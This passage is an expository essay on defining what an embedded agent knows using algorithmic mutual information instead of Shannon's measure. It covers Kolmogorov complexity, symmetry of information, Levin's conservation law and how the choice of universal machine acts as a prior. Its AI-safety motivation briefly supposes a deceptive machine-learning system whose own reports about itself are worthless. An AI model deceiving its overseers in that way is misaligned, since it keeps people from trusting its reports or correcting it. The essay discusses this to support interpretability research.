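# Defining what an agent knows without an observer's prior: the approach from algorithmic information theory

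## Why look for a definition of knowledge that needs no observer's prior?

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed it independently in the 1960s. The theory also defines algorithmic mutual information, which measures how much information one individual object contains about another. This makes it a candidate for defining what a physical thing, such as an animal or a robot, knows about the world around it. The more familiar measure of shared information, from the theory Claude Shannon published in 1948, requires a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, and somebody has to choose that distribution.

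In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, the independent researcher Alex Flint (2021) imagines a closed shipping container with plants, animals and computers inside. Someone points to one region of the container and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what physical fact would make the claim true, and a definition of knowledge that needs no observer's prior has to answer that question. He also asks it about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules based on the state of their neighbors. A person can have the complete state of the grid and still not know how a region encodes its supposed knowledge, or where the supposed agent ends and its environment begins.

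Flint asked for a definition that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge, which any entity that exerts goal-directed influence over the future must meet. The definition should apply to any region of space without assuming a particular structure inside or outside that region. It may use the words "agent" and "computer" only if it explains them in more basic terms. Flint did not ask for a practical way to detect knowledge, so a definition that nobody could compute might still qualify.

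Interest in the question comes partly from AI safety. Flint wanted to examine the internals of a machine-learning system, such as the one that steers a robot vacuum, to find out what it had learned about people, because a deceptive system's own reports would be worthless. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a model that predicts camera footage, and described the problem of training it to report facts that the footage does not show, such as that a thief has tampered with the camera. They admitted that they had no formal definition of "knowledge". The essay *ELK Thought Dump* argues that a solution may have to rely on one.

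### Embedded agents

Most theories of rational behavior place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to a man playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Real agents are embedded, meaning that they are physical parts of the world they have knowledge about. They are smaller than that world, are made of the same kinds of parts, and have no clear boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave.

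The difference affects where a probability distribution could come from. The player can list possible games, give each a probability, and strike out the games that conflict with what appears on the screen. This is Bayesian reasoning, and his starting probabilities, called a prior, could serve to measure what he has learned. An embedded agent, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, is too small to store even one accurate and detailed model of its world. It may contain no distribution over complete states of the world, and a paper map certainly contains none. Anyone who wants to apply Shannon's measure to an embedded agent or a map therefore has to supply a distribution from outside. This is the observer's prior, the probabilities that the person describing the agent assigns to the possible states of the world.

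### How Shannon's measure depends on the observer

Shannon's basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about the value of a variable X. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

The entropy of X is log₂ N when X has N equally likely values, and zero when one value is certain. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain entropy through an observer who knows the distribution and is about to see the value. Entropy is the observer's uncertainty before looking, and also the average amount of information the observer gains by looking. To within one bit, it is also the average length of the best code for reporting the values of X.

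Shannon mutual information extends this to two variables:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after the observer learns Y, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Mutual information is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so learning either variable reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount on average.

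Observers with different priors can calculate different amounts of information for the same memory in the same physical state. Suppose a computer in the container looks for an object that may lie in any of eight places and stores the number of the right place in its memory without error. Let X be the place and M the content of the memory. Since M determines X, the remaining uncertainty H(X|M) is zero, and the mutual information equals H(X). An observer who considers the eight places equally likely calculates log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Another observer, who saw someone carry the object into the left half of the container, is left with four equally likely places and calculates 2 bits. For an observer who watched the object go into place five, H(X) is zero, so the memory carries no information about X.

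An observer who is already certain is a particular problem for Flint's question, because in the Game of Life version the questioner provides a snapshot of the whole grid. Anyone who has studied the snapshot has no uncertainty about any part of it, so for that observer every region has zero entropy and any two regions have zero mutual information.

In other cases, more certainty raises the figure. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, gave the example of a one-time pad in a comment on Flint's series of posts. A one-time pad encrypts a message A by combining it with a random key B of the same length. The encrypted text, C = A xor B, has a 1 wherever A and B differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If A is 1011 and B is 0110, C is 1101. Consider an observer who thinks all sixteen possible keys equally likely. Each of the sixteen possible messages would produce 1101 under exactly one key,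 so seeing C doesn't change the observer's probabilities for A, and I(C;A) = 0. An observer who knows the key can recover A from C. If that observer initially thought all messages equally likely, I(C;A) = 4 bits.

Varma used the example to answer a worry about stray light. Photons that bounce off an object leave traces on everything nearby, so even the metal case of a computer seems to gain information about where the object is. Varma replied that these traces are noise to an observer who is uncertain about what else affected the light. An observer who is more certain about those other influences would see knowledge accumulating in the traces, as it does on photographic film.

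Abram Demski accepts all this and treats knowledge as relative to whoever describes the agent. That approach would not give Flint a purely physical criterion, because whether a region counts as containing knowledge could change with the describer while the region and its surroundings stayed the same.

Mutual information is also an average over everything that might have happened, whereas Flint's region and its surroundings are each in one particular state. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 Russian paper, noted that the probabilistic measure can be negative for a single outcome. Suppose an observer is 90 percent sure that the object is in place five and spreads the remaining 10 percent evenly over the other seven places. The entropy is about 0.75 bits. If a reliable note then rules out place five, the other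 seven places become equally likely and the entropy rises to about 2.8 bits. By this measure the note conveyed roughly minus 2 bits, although it was true and corrected a mistake. The average over all the notes that might have arrived is positive, and Kolmogorov considered only this average a true measure of information.

### Running the system many times

Flint accepted that nobody can calculate mutual information from a single snapshot. He proposed running many simulations of the system, recording the state of the region and the state of its environment in each, and using the frequencies as the distribution. For the computer in the container, this means repeating the search with the object in different places and comparing what is in memory with where the object was. The method would reveal the correspondence however the computer encoded the object's location, even to an experimenter who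 did not realize that it was a computer.

But someone has to decide which runs to include. If the object starts equally often in each of the eight places, the frequencies yield 3 bits, and if it always starts in place five, they yield none. With the one-time pad, a fresh random key for every run gives zero, while one key for all the runs gives the full 4 bits. The experimenter who lists the runs now makes the choice that the observer made by adopting a prior. The laws of physics determine how each run continues from its starting state, or the probability of each continuation, but not how often each starting state should occur.

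The choice of the set of possible messages can make a measure of information absurd. In *Algorithmic information theory*, Shen (2014) points out that *The Brothers Karamazov* contains at most 4 bits of information if the possible messages are Dostoevsky's novels, since he wrote at most sixteen. Kolmogorov had similarly doubted that it was reasonable to place *War and Peace* in a set of "possible novels" and postulate a probability distribution over that set. He saw the same difficulty in biology, where measuring an organism's hereditary information by counting all the forms of life that have ever existed gives a figure below about 100 bits, which is far too low.

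Some systems have a natural distribution. Kolmogorov granted that Shannon's theory suits a channel that carries many loosely related messages, such as congratulatory telegrams, because long-run frequencies can serve as probabilities. A warehouse robot that locates thousands of parcels a day might qualify too. The right frequencies are much less clear for everything one animal has learned in its lifetime. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, observe that the distribution may be unknown to the observer or may not exist, and that treating probabilities as subjective degrees of belief does not remove the problem.

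### Information in a single object

Kolmogorov's alternative does away with the set of possibilities. One begins by writing the object down as a string of zeros and ones, x. A program is also a string of zeros and ones. A universal machine is a fixed computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes the universal machine U print x and then stop:

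K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

Grünwald and Vitányi use a version in which the machine must be able to tell from the program itself where the program ends. This makes some programs slightly longer but simplifies the comparison with Shannon's theory.

A program like "print 0 a million times" produces a string of a million zeros. The number one million takes 20 bits to write in binary, and the rest of the program is a short instruction that would be the same for any other count, so K is tiny compared with the length of the string. For a record of a million fair coin flips, the obvious program is a "print" instruction followed by the flips themselves, and it is slightly more than a million bits long.

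There is almost certainly no much shorter program for the flips. Fewer than 2^m programs have fewer than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so short programs can print only a small fraction of all long strings. Grünwald and Vitányi use this to show that the probability that n coin flips can be printed by a program of fewer than n − k bits is less than 2^−k. For the million flips, the chance that some program is more than 20 bits shorter is below one in a million.

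In Shannon's theory, the number of bits needed for the million zeros depends on their source. The best code for a source that emits every million-bit message with equal probability uses a million bits for each message, including this one. If the source can emit only the million zeros, no bits are needed. K(x) is defined using a string, a program and a machine, without probabilities, so it is a property of the individual string. The coin in the example was only a way to get a patternless string, which would have the same complexity if someone had typed it by hand.

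K also reflects regularities that are hard to see in the string. The first million binary digits of π look as irregular as coin flips, but a short program can calculate them, so their complexity is small.

To relate two objects, one uses conditional complexity. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y at no cost:

K(x|y) = min { length of p : U(y, p) = x }.

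If y is a copy of x, a short program can produce x by copying y, so K(x|y) is small. If y has nothing to do with x, K(x|y) is about as large as K(x).

Kolmogorov gave an example that lies between these extremes. He considered one particular long table of random decimal digits and a second table made by replacing each digit with the last digit of its square. Specifying a random decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits without the second table. A 4 in the second table means that the original digit was 2 or 8, while a 0 or a 5 can only have come from the same digit. Eight of the ten digits leave two possibilities, which take one bit to tell apart, so a program that has the second table needs only about 0.8 bits per digit to restore the first. Kolmogorov counted the saving of about 2.5 bits per digit as the information that the second table conveys about the first.

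Program length also gives a different account of the one-time pad. Let A and B be separate records of a million coin flips, and let C again be A xor B, with B as the key. If the machine receives only C, the shortest program for A is almost certainly about a million bits long. If it also receives B, a short program can combine the two to produce A. These lengths depend on whether the machine receives the key, not on what an observer believes about it. For an embedded agent, the question becomes whether the agent itself contains the key.

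Despite these advantages, the approach has two limitations. First, changing the universal machine can shift complexities by up to a constant number of bits, so the measure means little for very short strings. Kolmogorov considered it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100. The memory that holds the number of one place out of eight is also too small for the theory, so a definition built on K can apply only to agents that hold a good deal of information. Second, no program can calculate K for every string. Flint's terms allow for this because they do not require a practical test.

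In a comment on Flint's post, Chloe Thompson connected the two lines of thought by proposing that a region in state r contains K(x) − K(x|r) bits of knowledge about x, where x is the actual value of whatever the knowledge concerns, such as the location of an object. One could then assess an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing what process had produced the inscription. Under this definition, a map also contains knowledge if someone draws a dot on it at random and the dot happens to mark the right spot. A single dot is too little information for K to measure reliably, but a long inscription that was accurate by luck would also count as knowledge. Thompson thought such cases should count, and suggested that anyone who wanted to exclude them could take an average over possible cases, which would again require a probability distribution.

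## How does algorithmic mutual information define what an agent knows?

Thompson's formula, K(x) − K(x|r), measures how much the state of a region shortens the description of x. Algorithmic mutual information expresses the same idea in a form that treats both strings alike:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

Here K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings and shows where one ends and the other begins. The shortest separate programs for x and y take K(x) + K(y) bits in total. A single program for both can use whatever the strings have in common, and I(x:y) is the number of bits this saves.

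If the strings are unrelated, they share no structure that a joint program could use, so I(x:y) is close to zero. If y is a copy of x, one program can print x twice, so the saving is about K(x). The saving is never negative, up to a constant, because a joint program can always run the two separate programs in sequence. Grünwald and Vitányi count this as an advantage over Shannon's theory, in which a single outcome, such as the note about place five, can carry negative information.

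The saving also cannot exceed the complexity of either string by more than a constant, which limits how much an embedded agent can know. If the shortest description of the agent's state has 500 bits, the agent knows at most about 500 bits about the world, however large the world is.

### The symmetry of information

A result called the chain rule connects this definition to Thompson's formula:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to a logarithmic error.

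Describing x and then describing y with the help of x is nearly the shortest way to describe the pair. Shannon entropies follow the same rule, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), which comes from rearranging averages. Grünwald and Vitányi find it remarkable that the rule also holds for individual strings, where no averaging can even out the differences. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin, then his student, first proved the version for individual strings.

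*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the proof in two halves. The easy half constructs a program for the pair by writing the shortest program for x, followed by the shortest program that turns x into y. To separate the two, the machine needs a record of the first program's length, which takes about 2 log₂ K(x) extra bits. K(x,y) is therefore at most K(x) + K(y|x) plus a logarithmic term.

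The harder half of the proof uses a counting argument to show that no joint program can be much shorter. Suppose the shortest program for the pair (x, y) has m bits. Fewer than 2^(m+1) pairs have programs of m bits or fewer. Call y′ a partner of x if (x, y′) is one of these pairs, and suppose x has about 2^l partners. Given x and m, a program can list the partners by running all programs of up to m bits in parallel and noting which pairs they print. About l more bits are then enough to specify y by its position in the list.

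There are fewer than 2^(m+1) pairs, so only about 2^(m−l) strings can have as many partners as x, which has about 2^l. A program can list these strings too, and it needs about m − l bits to give the position of x. The positions of x and y together take about m bits, so K(x) + K(y|x) is at most K(x,y) plus logarithmic terms for stating m and l.

The order of the two strings hardly affects the length of a joint description, so the chain rule can start with either one. Setting the two versions equal and rearranging gives

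K(x) − K(x|y) = K(y) − K(y|x) = I(x:y), up to logarithmic errors.

Kolmogorov's tables of digits illustrate the symmetry of information, which means that each table saves about as many bits in describing the other. The second table, which holds the last digits of the squares of the first table's digits, saves about 2.5 bits per digit in describing the first. The first table determines the second completely, so it saves the second table's entire complexity. This is also about 2.5 bits per digit, because the second table contains only the digits 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and 0 and 5 each appear half as often as each of the others.

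The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, and that of a million is about 20, so the errors are small compared with the length of a long string. They arise because no program can calculate K(x) from x in general. The shortest program for x, written x*, has length K(x) and produces x when run. If x* is given instead of x, the chain rule holds to within a constant. Péter Gács published this sharper version in 1974, and its proof is difficult.

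Kolmogorov's original 1965 expression, K(x) − K(x|y), which Thompson also uses, differs from I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) by at most a logarithmic amount. Levin explains in *Forbidden Information* that this difference is enough to break exact symmetry, and can even make the value rise when someone cuts off half of a string. I(x:y) has neither defect. The difference is negligible for a memory that shares thousands of bits with its surroundings.

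### The proposal and a worked example

To turn this into a definition of knowledge, one writes the state of the world as a string w and the state of the agent as a string a. The agent then knows

I(w:a) = K(w) − K(w|a) bits

about w, up to a logarithmic error. The string w may describe the whole world outside the agent or only the part of interest, such as a coastline.

Thompson developed the formula in 2021 from a comment by Chris Leong under Flint's post. Leong doubted that anyone could say what a collection of particles represents without some frame for interpreting it, but thought one could look for the simplest frame that works. As a first step, Leong suggested measuring the length of the shortest program that reproduces a given string. Thompson made this length conditional on the state of the region, then found that the resulting quantity was already known as absolute mutual information.

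Giulio Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reaches a similar definition from control theory. It treats the world and the device that regulates it as two programs, W and R, that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. By its definition, R contains an internal model of W if the algorithmic mutual information between them is positive by more than the usual logarithmic error, which means that knowing R makes the shortest description of W shorter. R need not contain a working replica of W, although an older principle in control theory requires one for perfect regulation.

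Ruffini gives three reasons for the definition: it applies to individual objects without a probability distribution, it has a concrete meaning as a reduction in description length, and changing the universal machine alters it by at most a constant. He uses it to argue that a successful regulator probably shares information with its world. His strings are the programs that govern everything the world and the regulator do, whereas Thompson's x is the value of one variable at one time. The formula works for either, so anyone who applies it has to specify which strings they mean.

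For a worked example, let w be a string of 1,000 bits without any pattern. The agent's memory, a, has 500 bits. The first 300 are copies of the first 300 bits of w, and the other 200 are random bits that have nothing to do with w. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the complexities are as follows:

- K(w) = 1,000, because a string without a pattern has no description much shorter than itself.
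- K(a) = 500, for the same reason.
- K(w,a) = 1,200, because a program for both needs the 1,000 bits of w and the 200 unrelated bits, and can copy the rest from w.

The agent therefore knows 1,000 + 500 − 1,200 = 300 bits about the world. The conditional formula gives the same result. A program that receives the memory needs only another 700 bits to produce w, so K(w) − K(w|a) = 1,000 − 700 = 300. Conversely, w supplies 300 of the memory's 500 bits, leaving 200, so K(a) − K(a|w) = 500 − 200 = 300.

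The calculation never used the probability of w, and the program lengths do not depend on who reads the strings. This removes the difficulty with the snapshot in Flint's Game of Life.

The definition also doesn't require anyone to know how the memory encodes the world. If the agent stored its 300 bits in reverse order, or swapped every 0 and 1, the shortest program would include a brief instruction to undo the change, and the mutual information would be almost the same. A complicated code reduces the mutual information by at most the length of the program that decodes it.

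The memory must make clear which part of the world its bits describe. Suppose the agent had copied 300 bits from scattered positions in w without recording the positions. One can find almost any 300-bit string in a patternless 1,000-bit string by skipping bits, so the copies would narrow down w very little. The agent would know far fewer than 300 bits about w, even though every stored bit was accurate.

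Thompson soon had doubts about the proposal. In a follow-up, Thompson wrote that averaging over possible cases, the remedy for lucky matches, gives a quantity close to Shannon mutual information, which Flint had already considered. A theorem about averages supports this. Thompson also withdrew a claim that the measure reflects how easily an agent can use what it has stored, and a law about the processing of information explains why it does not.

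### How the measure relates to Shannon's

Suppose that x and y come from a joint probability distribution P, and that some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. Let K(P) be the length of the shortest such program. Grünwald and Vitányi show that, up to constants,

I(X;Y) − K(P) ≤ average of I(x:y) ≤ I(X;Y) + 2K(P),

where the average weights each pair by its probability under P.

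The theorem follows from a relation between complexity and entropy. A program can contain instructions for calculating P and then use the best code for P, whose average length is close to the entropy. The average complexity of the outcomes is therefore at most the entropy plus K(P). It is also at least the entropy, because no code has a shorter average length than that.

Grünwald and Vitányi apply this to each of the three terms in K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y). The first two terms can each exceed their entropies by up to K(P), which gives the 2K(P) on the right. The third can also exceed its entropy by up to K(P), but it is subtracted, which gives the K(P) on the left.

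In the worked example, suppose fair coin flips determine w, and the agent always copies the first 300 bits and adds 200 flips of its own. A short program can describe this procedure, so K(P) is small. Shannon mutual information is exactly 300 bits, and by the theorem the algorithmic measure also averages about 300. If a researcher can repeat a situation many times under a simple, known distribution, the new measure adds almost nothing to Shannon's on average.

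The two measures can differ widely when the distribution is complicated. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) considers a distribution P that gives probability one to a single pair in which x and y are the same string. Shannon mutual information is zero because there is no uncertainty. But if the string has 1,000 patternless bits, algorithmic mutual information is about 1,000. This is consistent with the theorem because a program that calculates P has to contain the string, so K(P) is also about 1,000.

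An observer who has already read w has a prior of this kind, which assigns zero uncertainty to w only because all 1,000 bits of w are written into it. Shannon's measure does not count those bits, while the algorithmic measure counts every bit that the universal machine is not given. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that if the machine is given P as input, the K(P) terms disappear and the two measures agree on average to within a constant, even for distributions that no program can calculate.

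The theorem therefore leaves two uses for algorithmic mutual information. First, it can be applied to a single outcome. Fair coin flips could, with minuscule probability, produce a w of 1,000 zeros. Shannon mutual information would still be 300 bits, because it depends on the procedure and not the outcome. Algorithmic mutual information would be close to zero, because a short program can print 1,000 zeros without using the memory. Second, it can be used when the distribution is unknown or nobody can justify one, as in Flint's container.

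The measure may not avoid a prior altogether, because the program lengths depend on a universal machine, which someone also has to choose.

### Why processing cannot create knowledge

A definition of knowledge should give a sensible account of how an agent comes to know more. Levin published the relevant law in 1974. For any program f that turns strings into strings,

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + c,

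where c is a constant and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that carries out f. Epstein (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Information Between Probabilities*, states the law in this form. Levin's paper also covered infinite sequences but contained no proofs. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, supplied the last missing one, for processes that involve chance.

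The proof for ordinary strings combines two programs. One turns x into z = f(x), and the other turns z into y. Running them in sequence turns x into y, so the shortest description of y given x cannot be much longer than the two programs together. x therefore shortens the description of y by at least as many bits as z does, minus about K(f).

Shannon's data processing inequality is a similar law without the K(f) term. The algorithmic version needs that term because a program can itself contain information. Suppose f ignores its input and prints the 1,000 bits of w. An agent with an empty memory could run f and end up with a perfect copy of the world, but f would be about 1,000 bits long because it already contained that information.

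An embedded agent mostly lacks this loophole, because its programs are part of its physical state and a complete description a already includes them. The only other rule is how the machinery runs whatever program it holds, and if that rule is simple, it adds only a few bits. An agent that is cut off from the world and follows such a rule can lose knowledge by erasing its memory, but it cannot gain more than those few bits, however long it thinks.

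An agent is also unlikely to gain much knowledge by guessing. Levin's law for random processes implies that the probability of gaining d bits by chance is at most 2^−d, up to a constant factor. An agent that extends its 300 bits by flipping a coin has about a one in a million chance of getting the next 20 right. For the same reason, a long inscription that is accurate by luck, which Thompson's definition counts as knowledge, will almost never occur.

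Knowledge must therefore either be in the agent from the start or come from contact with the world. When the agent adds an observation o to its memory, its knowledge grows by at most about K(o|a), the number of bits needed to describe o given the agent's state a. A sensor that delivers eight bits can add at most about eight bits of knowledge. An observation the agent could have calculated in advance adds nothing.

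Within that limit, how much an observation adds to an agent's knowledge depends on what the agent already has. For example, an agent might hold a 300-bit message about the world, encrypted with a one-time pad. The encrypted text alone gives the agent no knowledge of the message. When the agent receives the key, its knowledge rises by 300 bits, even though the key alone shares no information with the world. This does not violate the law about chance, because the key is not a fresh random string but the same one used to encrypt the message.

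Some knowledge may be present before any observation. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use algorithmic mutual information to measure this knowledge in programs that make predictions. They compare such programs with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones, and that no computer can carry out in full. They prove that a predictor can outperform this method only to the extent that it shares algorithmic information with the data, which they describe as the extent to which it "knew the answer" in advance. They add that no algorithm can generate such information. In their account, a predictor with this advantage must have received it from a source such as its designers or its evolutionary history.

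Levin suggests that the law applies to any physical process, not only to algorithms and chance. He thinks no method could produce substantial information about particular sequences that mathematics defines but no program can calculate. This is an assumption about physics, not a theorem. It does not rule out learning about a coastline, because an explorer can observe it, whereas such a sequence cannot be looked up anywhere.

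Levin's law explains why Thompson withdrew the claim about usability. Thompson had compared a map of an area with raw sensor readings from a go-kart driven around it. The map is easier to use, because working out where a left turn leads takes a longer algorithm when starting from the readings. Thompson first thought that K(x|r) would reflect this difference. But if a program can calculate the map from the readings, the map cannot contain more information about the roads than the readings do, except for what the program itself contributes. The measure depends on the program's length, not its running time, and Thompson recognized that the original comment had confused the two. By this definition, an agent with the readings knows at least nearly as much about the roads as an agent with the map, even if it would need a thousand years to work out where the left turn leads.

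## Is the choice of universal machine a prior in disguise?

Algorithmic mutual information compares the lengths of programs, which depend on the machine that runs them. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. If whoever measures an agent's knowledge can choose the machine freely, that choice might have the same effect as an observer's prior. The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice can matter.

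### The invariance theorem

Let K_U(x) be the complexity of x measured on the machine U, and K_V(x) its complexity on V. For any two universal machines there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof relies on an interpreter, a program that makes one machine imitate another. Since U is universal, there is a string r that makes U treat whatever follows as a program for V. Let q be the shortest program that prints x on V. Then U prints x when given r followed by q, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of r. An interpreter s that makes V imitate U gives the same bound with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so c is the same for every string. Bédard gives the example of Lisp and Python, whose shortest programs for any string differ in length by at most a fixed amount.

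The proof assumes that an interpreter can pass on the other machine's program without making it longer, so the theorem doesn't cover machines for which this fails. Bédard describes one that can run every program but reads each program as a number written in tally marks, so a 20-bit program takes more than a million symbols.

Because of the constant, the complexity of a single string has no exact value. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a statement such as K(a) = b is "not very meaningful". Comparisons are meaningful only when the differences are much larger than c.

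Mutual information inherits the problem three times, once for each term in K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y). Writing |r| and |s| for the lengths of the interpreters and applying the inequalities to each term gives

I_U(x:y) − 2|r| − |s| ≤ I_V(x:y) ≤ I_U(x:y) + |r| + 2|s|.

If both interpreters are 1,000 bits long, changing the machine can raise or lower the result by up to 3,000 bits. For an agent that shares a million bits with its surroundings, that is an error of at most 0.3 percent. But the agent in the worked example knew only 300 bits, so the theorem does not guarantee that another machine would give a positive figure. Locating an object among eight places takes three bits, which is far too few for the measure to detect.

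The order in which one chooses the machines and the string also matters. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if one fixes two machines and then considers longer and longer strings, the two complexities per bit converge. But if one starts with a particular string and then chooses the machines, the difference between the complexities can be "literally anything". Flint's question is of the second kind, because the container is already in a particular state when someone asks what a region of it knows.

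### Two rigged machines

Suppose someone wants to show that an agent knows nothing. They could choose a machine V that works like U but gives every program a copy of the agent's state, a. V is universal, because a program can ignore the copy. The complexity of any string x on V is its complexity on U conditional on a: K_V(x) = K(x|a).

In the worked example, the agent's 500-bit memory held 300 of the 1,000 bits of w. On V, a program for w needs only the 700 bits missing from the memory, a program for a needs almost none, and a program for both needs 700. The mutual information is therefore 700 + 0 − 700 = 0, although nothing about the agent or the world has changed.

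Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) uses a simpler machine to show how much the choice can matter. The machine stores a string of a million coin flips and prints it when the program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine. The stored string therefore takes one bit on Müller's machine, compared with about a million bits on the ordinary one.

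If Müller's machine stored a instead, K(a) would be 1. K(w) and K(w,a) would each rise by one bit, because only the program 0 can use the stored copy. The agent would then know 1,001 + 1 − 1,201 = −199 bits about the world. The rule that mutual information is never negative holds only up to a constant, and for this machine the constant includes the number of bits needed to describe a.

The choice of machine can also create knowledge where there seemed to be none. Let x and y be separate records of 1,000 coin flips, and let z = x xor y. On an ordinary machine, x and y take 1,000 bits each and 2,000 together, so they share no information. Suppose another machine, V, gives every program access to z without counting it toward the program's length. Access to z doesn't shorten the description of either string alone, because z looks random without the other string. But a program that has printed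 x can combine it with z to produce y, so the pair takes only 1,000 bits. On V, the two strings therefore share 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits.

This is the same situation as the one-time pad, with x as a message about the world, y as the encrypted text in the agent's memory, and z as the key. Two people with different machines disagree about how much information the text carries, as two observers did in Shannon's theory. Whether the machine receives the key is objective only once someone has fixed what the machine already contains.

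Both results follow from a general formula. On a machine that gives every program access to z,

I_V(x:y) = I(x:y) − I(x:z) − I(y:z) + I((x,y):z), up to logarithmic errors.

The formula follows from replacing each complexity K(·) in the definition with K(·|z), which equals K(·) − I(·:z). For the first machine, where z is the agent's own state, the formula gives 300 − 300 − 500 + 500 = 0. For the second machine, it gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1,000 = 1,000.

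None of the three corrections can exceed I((x,y):z), the information that z contains about the agent and the world together. A machine can therefore store any amount of unrelated data without affecting the result, even though this makes its interpreter very long. The invariance theorem allows for the worst case, which occurs only if the machine contains information about the agent and world being measured. Levin's law for random processes implies that a random z has about a one in a million chance of sharing 20 bits with a given agent and its world. Someone who chooses the machine without information about the agent and world is therefore very unlikely to bias the measurement by accident.

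In practice, people design machines in the same world the agents inhabit. Some programming languages, for example, come with tables of time zones. On a machine that includes such a table, an agent's memorized copy of it does not count as knowledge, just as in Shannon's theory a memory carries no information for an observer who is already certain of its content.

### The universal prior

The connection between machines and priors is exact. Imagine feeding a universal machine random bits, one coin flip at a time, until it prints something and stops. A particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^−|p|. The universal prior of x is the total probability of all programs that print it:

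m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over every p with U(p) = x.

Solomonoff had this idea in the 1960s, but with his original kind of program the sum was infinite. A program that prints x and ignores any bits that follow the program would be counted again for every possible continuation. Allowing only programs that mark their own end solves this. Then no program is the beginning of another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The total is less than 1 because some sequences of flips make the machine run forever.

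The coding theorem, which Bédard proves in his lecture notes, relates this probability to complexity:

K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to a constant.

One half is immediate because the shortest program for x contributes 2^−K(x) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. The other half is more surprising because a string with no short program might have a huge number of long ones, which could make m(x) much larger than 2^−K(x).

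To rule this out, the proof constructs a new machine T, which runs all programs of U in parallel and keeps a running total of the probability of each string. When the total for x first reaches 2^−k, T reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. As the total grows, T reserves shorter codewords for x. A codeword of k + 1 bits has probability 2^−(k+1), so the last codeword reserved for x has a probability of at most m(x)/2. Each earlier one is at most half as probable as the next, so together they have a probability of at most m(x). The codewords for all strings then have a combined probability of at most 1, so by a result called Kraft's inequality, T can choose them so that none is the beginning of another. T therefore has a program for x of about −log₂ m(x) bits, which U can run when it is preceded by a fixed interpreter for T.

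Substituting the coding theorem into the definition of mutual information gives

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) = log₂ [ m(x,y) / (m(x) m(y)) ], up to a constant.

Shannon mutual information is the average of log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] over all pairs of outcomes. The algorithmic version is the same logarithm for one pair, with m in place of p. In the worked example, m(w,a) is about 2^−1,200, while m(w) m(a) is about 2^−1,500. The actual pair of states is therefore about 2^300 times as probable as it would be if the two strings came from independent runs of the machine, so their mutual information is about 300 bits.

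This reading requires m(x) to be the marginal probability of x under the joint distribution m(x,y), that is, the sum of m(x,y) over all y. Bédard's notes contain the main step in showing that m(x) and this sum agree up to a constant factor. The definition that was supposed to need no probability distribution is therefore pointwise mutual information under one particular prior.

Unlike the observer's priors that caused trouble for Shannon's measure, this prior does not change when someone watches an object go into place five, and it applies to every agent and world that one can write as a string. It also dominates every distribution μ that a program can approximate from below, which means that m(x) is at least μ(x) times a positive constant that does not depend on x. It gives every finite string a positive probability.

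But an observer's information can get back into the prior through a rigged machine. On a machine that contains z, the prior of x is m(x|z), the probability that U prints x from random bits when it also receives z. Someone who started with m would hold these same probabilities after reading z.

Sterkenburg generalizes the equivalence for predictions about sequences of bits. A version of the universal prior for sequences is a weighted mixture of all the distributions that a program can approximate from below, including defective ones that add up to less than 1. He presents a theorem that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights. In his view, a string is compressible only relative to a method of description, just as it is probable only relative to a distribution. If so, choosing a machine is choosing a prior, and the remaining question is how much harm the choice does.

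### Prediction, action and experience

Most of the debate about universal priors concerns prediction, and only part of it carries over to knowledge. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers someone who has seen ten zeros and wants to predict the next digit. The program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by endless ones on a "natural" machine, but longer on a "gruesome" one, so someone using the gruesome machine would predict a one. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction reply that the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. Neth objects that computable approximations can fail to converge, so Solomonoff prediction either depends on the choice of machine or is useless in practice.

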